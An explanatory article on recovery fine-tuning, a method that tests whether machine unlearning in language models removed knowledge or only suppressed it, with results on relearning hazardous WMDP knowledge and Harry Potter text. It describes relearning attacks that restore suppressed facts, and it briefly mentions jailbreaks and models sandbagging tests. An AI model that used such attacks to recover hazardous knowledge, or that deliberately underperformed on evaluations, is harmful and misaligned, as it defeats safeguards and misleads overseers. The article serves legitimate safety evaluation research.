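# Recovery fine-tuning: testing whether unlearned knowledge was removed from a language model or only suppressed

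## What unlearning is meant to do, and why a low score does not settle it

Recovery fine-tuning tests whether machine unlearning removed knowledge from a language model or only suppressed it. Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In the test, researchers briefly retrain the unlearned model on data that does not contain the forgotten facts, then ask about those facts again. If the model can answer again, and the new data did not help it do so, the knowledge was still in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and unlearning had only stopped the model from giving the answers.

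Developers may want a model to forget for several reasons, including privacy and copyright. Language models train on huge amounts of text scraped from the web and memorize some of it, including personal details, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to demand erasure. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather chatbots did not answer questions about them. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions a €15 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that a court later overturned. On copyright, the same paper notes that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

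Unlearning is also meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. Li and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge would be safer even then, because a jailbreak could not extract what the model doesn't know. This argument fails if the model still has the knowledge and has only learned to refuse more thoroughly.

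The sure way to make a model forget data is to train a new model without it, but hardly anyone has the computing power to do so. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama2-7b took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train, while the paper's unlearning run on that model took about one. Practical methods therefore adjust the finished model, using two collections of text. The forget set holds the data or facts that the method should remove. The retain set holds material on which the model should keep its performance, so that removing knowledge of one novelist does not damage its knowledge of other literature. For hazardous biology, a typical forget set is a collection of research papers and a typical retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text.

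### How the common methods work

In ordinary training, a model reads text and predicts each next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word that came next, and every training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. For example, after enough training on the sentence "Ilse Varnholt grew up in Brask", about an invented novelist and her invented hometown, the model gives "Brask" a high probability after the first five words.

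Gradient ascent takes such steps in the opposite direction on the forget set, so the probability of "Brask" falls. The loss can rise without limit, so the pressure on the weights does not let up once the answer is out of reach. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general abilities quickly dropped to zero and that it wrote gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write its loss as

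Loss_GD = −Loss_forget + α · Loss_retain

where α sets how much the retained knowledge counts. With α at zero, this is plain gradient ascent again.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to address the collapse. NPO also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but it gives each answer less weight as its probability falls relative to the original model's. With the method's parameter β set to 1, an answer that has become ten times less likely has about a fifth of its starting weight.

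Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. RMU changes the weights so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random vector at a chosen layer, while retain-set text still produces roughly the same activations as before.

Another approach is to train on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger turned each incorrect option of a multiple-choice question into a plain sentence and trained on those, so the training data might include both that Varnholt grew up in Tolmen and that she grew up in Pell. Eldan and Russinovich looked for a subtler replacement, the word that a model would have predicted if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. They explain that reversing the loss suited their case badly because penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is"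 mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. Other methods teach the model to refuse, and *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists these as a separate mainstream family.

Many of these methods can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A recovery run can use it too.

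Researchers test unlearning methods on a few shared benchmarks. TOFU consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Who's Harry Potter, from Eldan and Russinovich's paper, uses the Harry Potter novels as the text to be forgotten. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP to compare a new method with NPO and RMU.

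Scores on such benchmarks can look like a clear success. Li and colleagues applied CUT, their first version of what became RMU, to the model Zephyr-7B. Its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only a point and a half.

### Two definitions of removal

Those numbers are consistent with both removal and suppression. Removal means the weights no longer carry information about the fact after unlearning, while suppression means the fact is still in the weights but the model no longer outputs it when asked ordinary questions.

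Deeb and Roger make "carry information" precise with a question about the World Health Organization: is its founding year 1948 or 1949? (It is 1948.) Imagine a second world in which the right answer is 1949 and all the documents reflect that. Train a model in each world, then apply the same unlearning method to both. If the method removes the fact, the resulting weights should not differ in any way that depends on the year. They may differ by chance, because training involves randomness, but someone who examined a set of weights with unlimited skill could do no better than a coin toss at telling which world it came from. With θ for the trained weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the answer, removal means

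I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely at the outset, the uncertainty is one bit. Weights that always give the year away carry the whole bit. If the best possible reader of the weights is right 90% of the time, whichever the year, about 0.53 bits remain, and at 50% nothing does.

Deeb and Roger apply this measure only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out some answers, such as the WHO being a million years old, and no unlearning method could be expected to change that. Mutual information is defined for random variables, but a developer has one model and one true answer. The developer therefore can't calculate it from a single set of weights and has to infer it from indirect evidence, such as accuracy over many facts of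 the same kind.

The other, older definition compares the unlearned model with a retrained model, one trained in the same way on everything except the forget set. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, required that no computation on the unlearned weights could distinguish them from the weights of a network that had never seen the data. In the exact form given by Xu and colleagues, the two kinds of weights must follow the same probability distribution over the randomness of training, so agreement on a list of prompts is not enough. Work on language models often uses a weaker requirement. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, want the unlearned model to behave like the retrained one.

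A model can meet the retraining definition without meeting the information definition, and vice versa. Suppose the forget set is a magazine profile of Ilse Varnholt, and a festival programme in the retain set also names Brask as her home town. A model retrained without the profile may still name the town correctly. An unlearned model that matches it meets the retraining definition, though its weights still carry information about the town. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", uses this possibility to argue that lowering an answer's probability is not a criterion for deletion. Conversely, setting every weight to zero would remove all information about Brask, but the resulting model would not behave like any retrained model. An exact match with retraining guarantees zero mutual information only when the retain data contain no trace of the answer.

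Which definition fits depends on the reason for unlearning. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for undoing the influence of particular examples, which is what someone wants when they ask a company to delete one record. It uses "unlearning" for removing the wider knowledge or behaviour that the examples illustrate, which is the aim when the concern is weapons. Recovery fine-tuning is most relevant to the information definition, because it tests for facts that remain in the weights, whatever their source.

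### Why a low score fits both removal and suppression

Golatkar and colleagues showed the problem with small image classifiers. One of their comparison methods, called Hiding, deletes a network's output for one class, such as one celebrity out of ten, and leaves the layers underneath unchanged. The network then has an error of 100% on pictures of that person, the same as a network retrained without any of those pictures. But the network with the deleted output still contains everything it learned about the person's face.

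A variant of the experiment shows that the worst possible score is not the right target. When the task was to forget only a hundred of a person's pictures, the network retrained without them got just 15.3% of them wrong, because it had learned the face from the person's other pictures. Hiding still produced an error of 100%, so the score alone would have ranked it above actual retraining.

A language model can also retain information that its output does not reveal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model into a backbone, which turns text into internal states, and a decoder, which turns those states into words. The paper derives an upper limit on how much the output reveals about a sensitive fact and a lower limit on how much the internal states contain. Changing the decoder can bring the upper limit close to zero, while the lower limit depends only on the backbone and stays above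 zero. This proves that a model can have hidden knowledge but not that any given model does, although *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, judges that many existing methods suppress the expression of information without removing it entirely.

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model without the knowledge would score near 25%, but so would a model that still stored the facts if something scrambled its choice between the stored fact and the answer. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model has to be able to tell which option is right to avoid it so reliably.

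One response to a low score is to try different prompts. Maini and colleagues worried that unlearning might change a model's output only around the phrasing used in training, and that a model which declines to answer may still contain the answer. If a reworded question or a jailbreak gets the fact out, the fact was still there, but a failed attempt shows very little because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger point out that RMU resisted many automated attacks but failed against prompts that people wrote by hand.

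Looking inside the model seems a better test, and the usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of models treated with CUT. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that their method does not merely mask the information.

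A failed probe does not show that a fact is gone from the weights. A probe measures only activations, and a fact stored in the weights shows up in them only if the model retrieves it while processing the question. A method that disrupts the activations could block retrieval and leave the stored fact untouched. Deeb and Roger make the same distinction between activations and weights. They checked directly whether facts remained in the RMU-treated copy of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, the kind of model on which probes fail. After a short re-training on some of the forgotten facts, the model regained most of its lost accuracy on others.

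### Relearning time and its missing baseline

Retraining a model to find out what it has kept predates language-model unlearning. Golatkar and colleagues retrained their treated networks on the forgotten images and counted the passes through the data until the loss reached a fixed threshold, which they called the re-learn time. The reasoning is that a network should relearn what it has kept faster than it would learn something new, as people do with a language they once spoke. Networks treated with reversed gradients or random labels relearned the images very quickly, even though their error rates had looked fairly convincing in tests that removed a whole class. Golatkar and colleagues' own method, which adds noise to the weights, led to slower relearning, closer to that of a network that had never seen the data. Tarun and colleagues adopted the measure in 2023, and Lynch and colleagues applied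 it to language models in 2024.

Golatkar and colleagues could interpret their counts because their networks were small enough to retrain without the forgotten data, which gave them a model that had never seen that data to compare with. This comparison is rarely available for large language models. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark, describe it as the gold standard but typically impractical, because retraining is expensive and outsiders may lack the original training data. Without it, there is nothing to compare the relearning time with. If the unlearned model relearns Varnholt's home town after 40 training steps, that may be suspiciously fast, or it may be how long any capable model needs to learn a new fact about a stranger. Deeb and Roger consider this lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning time.

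Slow relearning is also hard to interpret, because a method can make training difficult without removing anything. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes the delay in relearning the goal of unlearning. Its upper bound on the delay depends partly on how poorly the model performs on the forget set, and partly on how hard it is for gradient descent to make progress on the loss surface near the unlearned weights. The shape of the loss surface can therefore slow relearning while the fact is still in the model. A long delay may be good enough for a developer who only wants to make an attack harder, but it is not evidence of removal.

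A more basic flaw is that the relearning run trains on the same facts the test asks about. A model trained often enough on "Ilse Varnholt grew up in Brask" will answer "Brask", whatever its weights contained beforehand. Researchers can limit this by keeping the run short, but they may then stop before a suppressed fact comes back.

The solution is to test the model on facts that were left out of the fine-tuning run. The tester trains the model on the home towns of some of the forgotten novelists (the recovery set) and keeps Varnholt and the others for questions only (the probe set). The towns are unrelated, so learning that one novelist comes from Tolmen gives no clue that another comes from Brask. A model that had lost the probe facts would still be guessing after the run. If it now names the right towns for many novelists in the probe set, that knowledge must still have been in its weights.

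## The basic test: re-train on some forgotten facts and ask about the rest

Deeb and Roger turned this idea into a complete procedure in October 2024 and revised one of their results in February 2025. They call the recovery set T, the probe set V and the training step retraining on T (RTT). Researchers were still using the procedure in 2026.

### The procedure step by step

The tester must first choose facts that the original model knows and that are independent of one another. Independent means that a person who knew every fact but one, plus the rest of the training data, would still have no realistic way to guess the missing one. For example, the tester could use the home towns of unrelated novelists but not the birth years of a pair of twins, because knowing one twin's birth year reveals the other's.

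The developer then applies the unlearning method to all the facts, and the tester randomly splits them into T and V. Splitting them before unlearning is equivalent, as long as the method treats both parts the same way.

Next, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T with the correct answers, then asks it the questions in V and counts how many it gets right.

The test assumes that unlearning affected T and V in much the same way. If the method only taught the model to avoid a certain kind of question, training on T teaches it to answer such questions again, which also weakens its avoidance of the questions in V. The answers to V can then return even though T contains none of them. If the method removed the facts, the same training would still make the model try to answer the questions in V, but it would score near chance. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*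 (2024), Roger's forum post about the study, adds that the test should for this reason be fairly robust to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

One reader of the post doubted this logic because the test might seem to show hidden knowledge where there was none. Perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a recognizable gap, and a little training on Harry Potter text might then restore the removed knowledge. The reply in the discussion was that such a gap would give little confidence that the facts were out of reach. Defining removal as zero mutual information leads to the same answer. If the shape of the gap determines that the invented novelist Ilse Varnholt comes from Brask and not from Tolmen, the weights still carry information about her home town. Because the facts are independent, the gap would have to encode each answer separately.

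### A contest between developer and attacker

Deeb and Roger describe the test as a contest. A developer picks an unlearning method, and an attacker who has the unlearned weights and the facts in T tries to recover the facts in V. With an openly released model this is a realistic threat, because anyone who already knows some of the removed facts can try it. The best unlearning method, U\*, is the one that leaves the most capable attacker with the lowest accuracy:

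U\* = argmin_U max_Attack E_(T,V)∼splits [ Accuracy_V( Attack_T( U_(T∪V)(θ) ) ) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- θ stands for the original model's weights, and U_(T∪V)(θ) for the weights after method U has worked on all the facts, T and V together.
- Attack_T is whatever the attacker then does to those weights with the help of T.
- Accuracy_V is the share of questions about V that the attacked model gets right.
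- E, the expectation, averages that share over random ways of splitting the facts, so that one lucky draw doesn't decide the outcome.
- "max" selects the attack with the highest average accuracy.
- "argmin" selects the unlearning method for which that highest average is lowest.

On four-option questions, a perfect unlearning method would hold every attacker to about 25% accuracy. Nobody can calculate the highest accuracy an attacker could reach, because that would require testing every possible attack. RTT is one such attack, so its accuracy is a lower bound on that maximum. High accuracy on V after RTT therefore shows that the weights still held the information, provided T did not give it away. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence of removal, because a better attack might have recovered more.

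### Four collections of facts

The ideal facts for this test would share little information with each other, be known to the model without extra training, and resemble what people want to unlearn in practice. No dataset fully meets all three criteria, so Deeb and Roger used four datasets.

| Collection | Facts | Where the model learned them | What keeps T and V apart | Retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
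| Years | Events of the 20th century and their years | Pretraining | Unrelated events, split at random | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | Pretraining | Different subject categories | Other MMLU categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | A filter for overlapping questions | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | Random generation | Some MMLU categories |

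A typical question in the Years dataset asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and offers 1975, 1978, 1971 and 1973. The options are so close together that it is hard to make an educated guess, and knowing the date of an unrelated event, such as Pac-Man's release in 1980, doesn't help. The drawback is that no developer needs to unlearn such dates.

Deeb and Roger sorted MMLU's subjects into ten categories with little in common. They put four categories in T, one in V and the other five in the retain set, so T and V never share a subject. One pair of example facts is about the coil of an electrical meter and Bill Clinton's leadership style.

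WMDP-Deduped is the closest of the four to a real use of unlearning. The original WMDP benchmark was unsuitable because some of its questions depend on the same information as others, and some test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions by searching for typical phrases, and the near-duplicates by measuring how similar the questions and answers were. They chose an aggressive filter so that training on T would not teach the model answers to V, accepting that only 785 of 3,260 questions remained and that most of those removed were not really duplicates.

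The facts in Random Birthdays are the most certain to be independent of one another, because the birth years were generated at random. But no model could already know these facts, so the experimenters first had to fine-tune theirs on them. This difference from the other datasets affected the results.

Deeb and Roger used five splits of 157 questions from each collection. Four splits (628 questions) formed T, and the fifth formed V. They ran each test with two different choices of V and averaged the results.

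### Unlearning on plain text, testing by multiple choice

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong options, which they call random incorrect answer (RIA).

They had GPT-4o rewrite each question and its answer as ordinary sentences, then applied the unlearning methods to those sentences. They used multiple choice for RTT and the final questions. Unlearning is supposed to remove a fact however someone words it, so a method that only spoils the model's answers to one format of question has not removed the fact.

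Deeb and Roger also used WMDP-Deduped to test how much the format of the unlearning text matters. RMU did better than gradient difference when the text was related to the subject but did not necessarily contain the tested facts. Gradient difference did best when the unlearning data had the same multiple-choice format as the test and the loss covered only the answer. They take this as a sign that RMU's effect spreads further beyond its training text. The format mostly did not affect whether the facts came back.

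Any method can reach a low score on the forget set by wrecking the model. Deeb and Roger therefore varied the strength of each method and, for their main results, counted only runs that reduced retain accuracy by at most 5% of its original value. If the original model answers 60% of the retain questions correctly, the unlearned model must still answer at least 57% correctly. They then ran RTT at several learning rates and used the one that gave the highest accuracy on V.

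To compare methods, they calculated a recovery rate, in which A is the share of V that a model answers correctly once it has gone through RTT:

Recovery rate = A_unlearned / A_original

The original model also goes through RTT because the training may improve its answers, for instance by familiarizing it with the question format. Suppose the unlearned model scores 30% on V before RTT and 63% after it, and the original model scores 70% after the same training. The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90%. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, so the baseline for the recovery rate is 25/70, or 36%, rather than zero.

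### Facts from pretraining came back

RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts more than RIA did. After RTT, accuracy returned nearly to its original level for all three methods on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, with a recovery rate of at least 88% in every case. By that measure, the methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

The MMLU result shows that the training data can have little in common with the questions. The model might train on engineering and law and then regain its accuracy in medicine, so whatever suppressed the answers was not specific to a subject. MMLU alone would be weaker evidence about stored facts, since a capable model can reason its way to some of the answers. But the model also recovered the exact years of events, which it could hardly have worked out by reasoning.

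Deeb and Roger also tested whether gradient difference or RMU could remove the facts if the unlearning were stronger and did less to preserve the model's other knowledge. For RMU on Years, they tried retain coefficients from 1,000 down to 0, where a smaller coefficient gives the retained knowledge less protection. At moderate strengths, accuracy on the forgotten years fell before retain accuracy had dropped much. At the most extreme strength, retain accuracy fell to 25%, which is no better than guessing, but the model's accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after RTT.

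They repeated the comparison on all four collections with permitted losses of 10%, 30% and 100% of retain accuracy. Even with no retain loss, RTT could often bring back the forgotten facts. The 88% figure comes from the runs within the 5% cap, and the results for stronger unlearning are less uniform. But they show that a model can lose much of its general ability and still keep the facts it was meant to forget, so it is unlikely that the need to preserve other knowledge kept the methods from removing these facts.

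Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the same procedure with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and again found that most of the lost accuracy on the forgotten questions came back. On a further filtered set of cybersecurity questions, the original model scored 57.6%. RMU brought this down to 28.7%, and retraining on T brought it back to 54.6%. Recovery was less complete on biology questions, where the score fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and rose again to 49.8%. The accuracy returned even though these RMU runs did far more damage than Deeb and Roger's cap would allow. Accuracy on MMLU, used here to measure general knowledge, fell from 65.1% to 52.8% in the cybersecurity run and to 45.5% in the biology run.

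### A control that never learned the facts

High accuracy on V is evidence of hidden knowledge only if training on T doesn't teach the model the facts in V. Deeb and Roger checked this directly with Random Birthdays by running RTT on a model they had never fine-tuned on the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Training on hundreds of invented names and birth years therefore teaches a model almost nothing about the others. If a model that once knew the birthdays scores far above 31.2% after unlearning and RTT, the extra accuracy has to come from knowledge it kept through unlearning. The control's six points above chance may be luck, especially since 31.2% was its highest result, or the model may have picked up a slight pattern in the answer options.

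The control covers only this collection. Llama 3 had already learned the facts in the other three during pretraining, and there is no copy of it that lacks only those facts. So for Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, the argument that T doesn't reveal the answers in V depends on how Deeb and Roger chose and filtered the questions. A leak would inflate the recovery rate. In Years, at least, the dates of several hundred unrelated events seem unlikely to reveal enough of the others to explain a rate of 88%.

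### Duplicate names and a changed conclusion

In the first version of the study, the invented birthdays seemed to come back just as the pretrained facts had. Roger's forum post claimed that no method came close to halving the accuracy on V after retraining for any of the four collections.

Then a reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found that they had accidentally used a few names more than once, with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with new names and repeated the experiments.

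With the corrected data, the recovery rate for the birthdays fell below 35% after gradient difference and RIA but stayed high after RMU. If the original model answers nearly all the birthday questions correctly, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 35%, close to the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the birthdays. Judging by this test alone, gradient difference and RIA had removed most of the information.

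It isn't obvious why a few repeated names made such a difference. Each copy of a name had its own birth year, so training on one copy should have pushed the model toward the wrong year for the other. In a separate stress test, Deeb and Roger built a model in which such birthdays were still stored but hidden, and RTT recovered most of them. The low recovery on the corrected data is therefore not simply a failure of RTT on this kind of fact.

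The forum announcement of the correction was broader than the note in the revised paper. According to the announcement, RTT could not recover the birthdays after unlearning, and unlearning seemed to have really removed them. It made no exception for RMU. According to the note, RTT cannot recover most of the information after gradient difference and RIA. The note is the better guide because it leaves room for the high recovery after RMU and does not imply that every trace of the birthdays was gone. The announcement did include the caveat that the finding came from a single collection of facts, although it held over several rounds of fine-tuning and unlearning.

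The results for the other three collections did not change, but the claim that RTT recovers at least 88% now applies only to facts learned in pretraining. A second conclusion of the study is that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look better than it is.

### Why facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove

Fine-tuning a finished model on a few hundred birthdays changes its weights somewhat. An unlearning method can remove the birthdays and disturb little else by moving the weights back to where they were. This doesn't work for a fact from pretraining, because the model learned it along with everything else, and no earlier set of weights lacks only that fact and has all the other knowledge.

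Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, put this argument into mathematical form. They measure how well a model knows the target concepts and count forgetting as successful when that score falls below a threshold. The required drop is γ. The cost is the amount by which the model's score on other concepts falls. For fine-tuned knowledge, the cost can be zero, because restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning is enough. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that

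cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − εγ/K > 0

where μ, K and ε are constants from those assumptions. Some loss of other knowledge is then unavoidable, and because the first term grows with the square of γ, the guaranteed loss rises faster than the amount of forgetting.

The proof concerns what is possible, and an actual unlearning method may not return the model to its old weights. Returning to them fully would also erase every other fact learned in the same fine-tuning run. A method could still have passed the Random Birthdays experiment this way, because the retain set consisted of MMLU questions and not of other birthdays. The TOFU benchmark makes this harder, since the model has to forget some invented authors and remember others that it learned about in the same way.

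Chew and colleagues also compared pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in models that handle both images and text. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning. Then they applied NPO to both kinds of knowledge with identical settings. In both models they tested, performance on the fine-tuned items dropped sharply during the first pass through the data, while performance on the pretrained items declined much more slowly. Fine-tuned knowledge therefore disappeared from the models' answers sooner, but without a recovery run these measurements can't show whether it has left the weights.

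Neither study separates the effect of teaching facts by fine-tuning from the effect of inventing them. Random birthdays are connected to nothing else that a model knows, which may make them easy to delete no matter when the model learned them. Recovery on Years is some evidence against this explanation, because it was much like recovery on MMLU and WMDP-Deduped. The exact year of an event is fairly isolated too, so if isolation made facts easier to delete, one might expect recovery on Years to fall somewhere between Random Birthdays and the other collections. A cleaner experiment would mix invented facts into the pretraining data, or fine-tune a model on real facts that it doesn't yet know.

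Unlearning doesn't always remove facts added by fine-tuning, either. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to make them forget 48 of the people but remember the other 60. The comparison model was fine-tuned the same way, but without the 48. Kaleem retrained the models on half of the forgotten people and measured how much accuracy rose on the other half.

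Models treated with NPO or RMU gained more than the comparison model. Kaleem's statistic measures how often a forgotten person drawn at random from the unlearned model shows a larger gain than one drawn at random from the comparison model, with ties counting half. A value of 50% would mean no difference. On the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, it was 58% to 61% for NPO and 82% for RMU. The advantage after NPO is modest, but the RMU result agrees with the result for birthdays, which also came back after RMU. Kaleem reached no conclusion about gradient difference, which seemed to have removed the birthdays, because it did too much general damage to both models before it had lowered their accuracy on the forgotten people far enough.

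*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly suppression in a much larger survey of fine-tuned facts. It examined 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors. In 85% of them, the forgotten authors were easier to detect in the model's internal states than in those of a model that had never learned about them.

A method that leaves fine-tuned facts recoverable has failed what is probably the easier test, and it is unlikely to do better on facts from pretraining. Success on fine-tuned facts doesn't imply success on pretraining facts, so TOFU scores are limited evidence that a method removes hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. A direct test has to use facts from pretraining, usually without a never-trained model for comparison. Its validity then depends almost entirely on the recovery set not revealing the answers.

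## How to build a recovery set that does not name the forgotten items

A recovery run that includes the tested facts teaches them to the model again, but researchers still run relearning tests this way. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, for example, briefly fine-tunes unlearned models on the forget set itself.

Leaving the items out also helps when an auditor has no permission to hold or pass on the forgotten text, for instance because it is someone's medical record or a method for growing a dangerous virus. A recovery set made from public text avoids this problem, unlike RTT, whose training set T consists of forgotten facts with their correct answers. Somebody still needs the answers to mark the test, but that can be the developer or a third party whom both sides trust, so the person who builds the recovery set never has to see them.

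The main designs come from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers who built the BLUR benchmark. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. The attacker's data may be about the same subject as a test question but must not contain its answer. They called training on such data benign relearning.

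### Four experiments with the answers left out

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on TOFU's invented authors and then used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of them. For each of the ten, they allowed one book in the recovery set, kept the author's other titles out, and tested whether the model could recall those missing titles. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the recovery set mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*. When prompted to complete a list of his most famous books, the original model continued with *Le Petit Sultan*, the unlearned model with "Tensor Law", and the model after the recovery run with *Le Petit Sultan* again.

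For a test on real novels, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter books, quiz questions and fan discussions, then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make it unlearn this material. The recovery text came from one of the novels, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. It still mentioned her friends and teachers often. GPT-4 wrote ten questions whose answer is Hermione Granger, such as which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model answered that question with "Emily", but after 400 steps of recovery training it answered correctly.

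In both tests, the missing name or title came back in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning. More unlearning steps made recovery harder, but the success rates don't show whether the heavier unlearning removed some of the facts or suppressed them too strongly for these runs to undo. Hu and colleagues also counted partial recoveries as failures, such as "The Whispering Heart" for *The Whisper of Hearts*. Longer recovery runs did not always help. After 1,600 steps, the answer to the house-elf question had changed from Hermione Granger to Dolores Umbridge.

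The third experiment used none of the forgotten text. Hu and colleagues unlearned the WMDP texts on biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7b-beta and Llama-3-8b. They picked 15 WMDP questions, looked up public articles on the subjects, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. For a question about influenza, they used two health-information pages about types of flu. They tested the models on 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr model scored 5.92.

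| Unlearning method, Zephyr-7b-beta | Weights changed in unlearning | Score after unlearning | Score after recovery run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | LoRA | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | LoRA | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | LoRA | 1 | 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent | All | 1.27 | 6.2 |
| Gradient difference | All | 1.29 | 6.13 |
| NPO | All | 1.29 | 4.97 |

These scores probably overstate how much specific knowledge returned, because unlearning had also damaged the model's ability to write. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.33 to 4.7 after gradient ascent on all weights and rose to 7.12 after the recovery run. Some of the gain on WMDP questions must therefore come from restored fluency. For example, the recovered model answered a question about smart-home security with a generic essay that still scored 6, while the original model's answer scored 7.

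Multiple-choice questions depend less on fluency, since the model only has to rank the options. Accuracy on these questions was 24.67% after gradient ascent and rose to 47.79% after training on general background text. This increase is better evidence that the model still had knowledge of the subject after unlearning.

With RMU, the two measures gave different results. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.8% to 30.9% after unlearning and rose back to 48.1% after recovery, but the grade for written answers only rose from 1.89 to 2.24. Most of those answers repeated a single token. When Hu and colleagues zeroed out the layer that RMU had corrupted and then ran recovery training, the grade reached 4.84. The low grade after ordinary recovery training therefore understated what the model still knew.

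The last experiment tested recall of exact wording. Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat memorize eight paragraphs from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then used gradient ascent or NPO to make it unlearn them. The recovery text consisted of general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4. The model was tested on continuing 15 passages from the excerpt, and each continuation was scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original word sequence it reproduces, up to a maximum of 1. With gradient ascent, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.19 after unlearning and rose to 0.78 after recovery fine-tuning. With NPO, it rose from 0.03 after unlearning to 0.72 after recovery fine-tuning. The recovery text could name Hermione because the model was tested on Rowling's sentences, not on the characters' names.

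### Could the recovery data have supplied the answers?

Hu and colleagues checked this for the TOFU titles by fine-tuning a copy of Phi-1.5 on the recovery set alone. This copy had never been trained on TOFU, and it produced none of the missing titles when tested after 15, 30, 48 and 60 steps. After the same numbers of fine-tuning steps, a model that had learned all of TOFU and then been unlearned for 30 steps produced missing titles for 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the authors. Because a model is very unlikely to guess a title such as *Le Petit Sultan*, even a few successes are strong evidence that the unlearned model had kept some knowledge of the titles.

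They ran the same kind of check for the memorized passages. A Llama-2-7b that had not been specially trained on the excerpt scored 0.1446 before it was given the character facts and 0.1407 afterwards, so the facts alone did not help it reproduce Rowling's sentences.

They reported no such check for the Hermione questions or for WMDP. In both cases the base models' pretraining had covered the subject, and a fresh copy of Llama 2 could presumably name Hermione without any recovery set. A possible substitute is ICLM-7B, a model pretrained without the novels, which *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) used as a comparison. A tester could fine-tune it on the text that omits Hermione and then ask it the ten questions. The model would have to fail those questions before the fine-tuning, since her name also appears all over the web.

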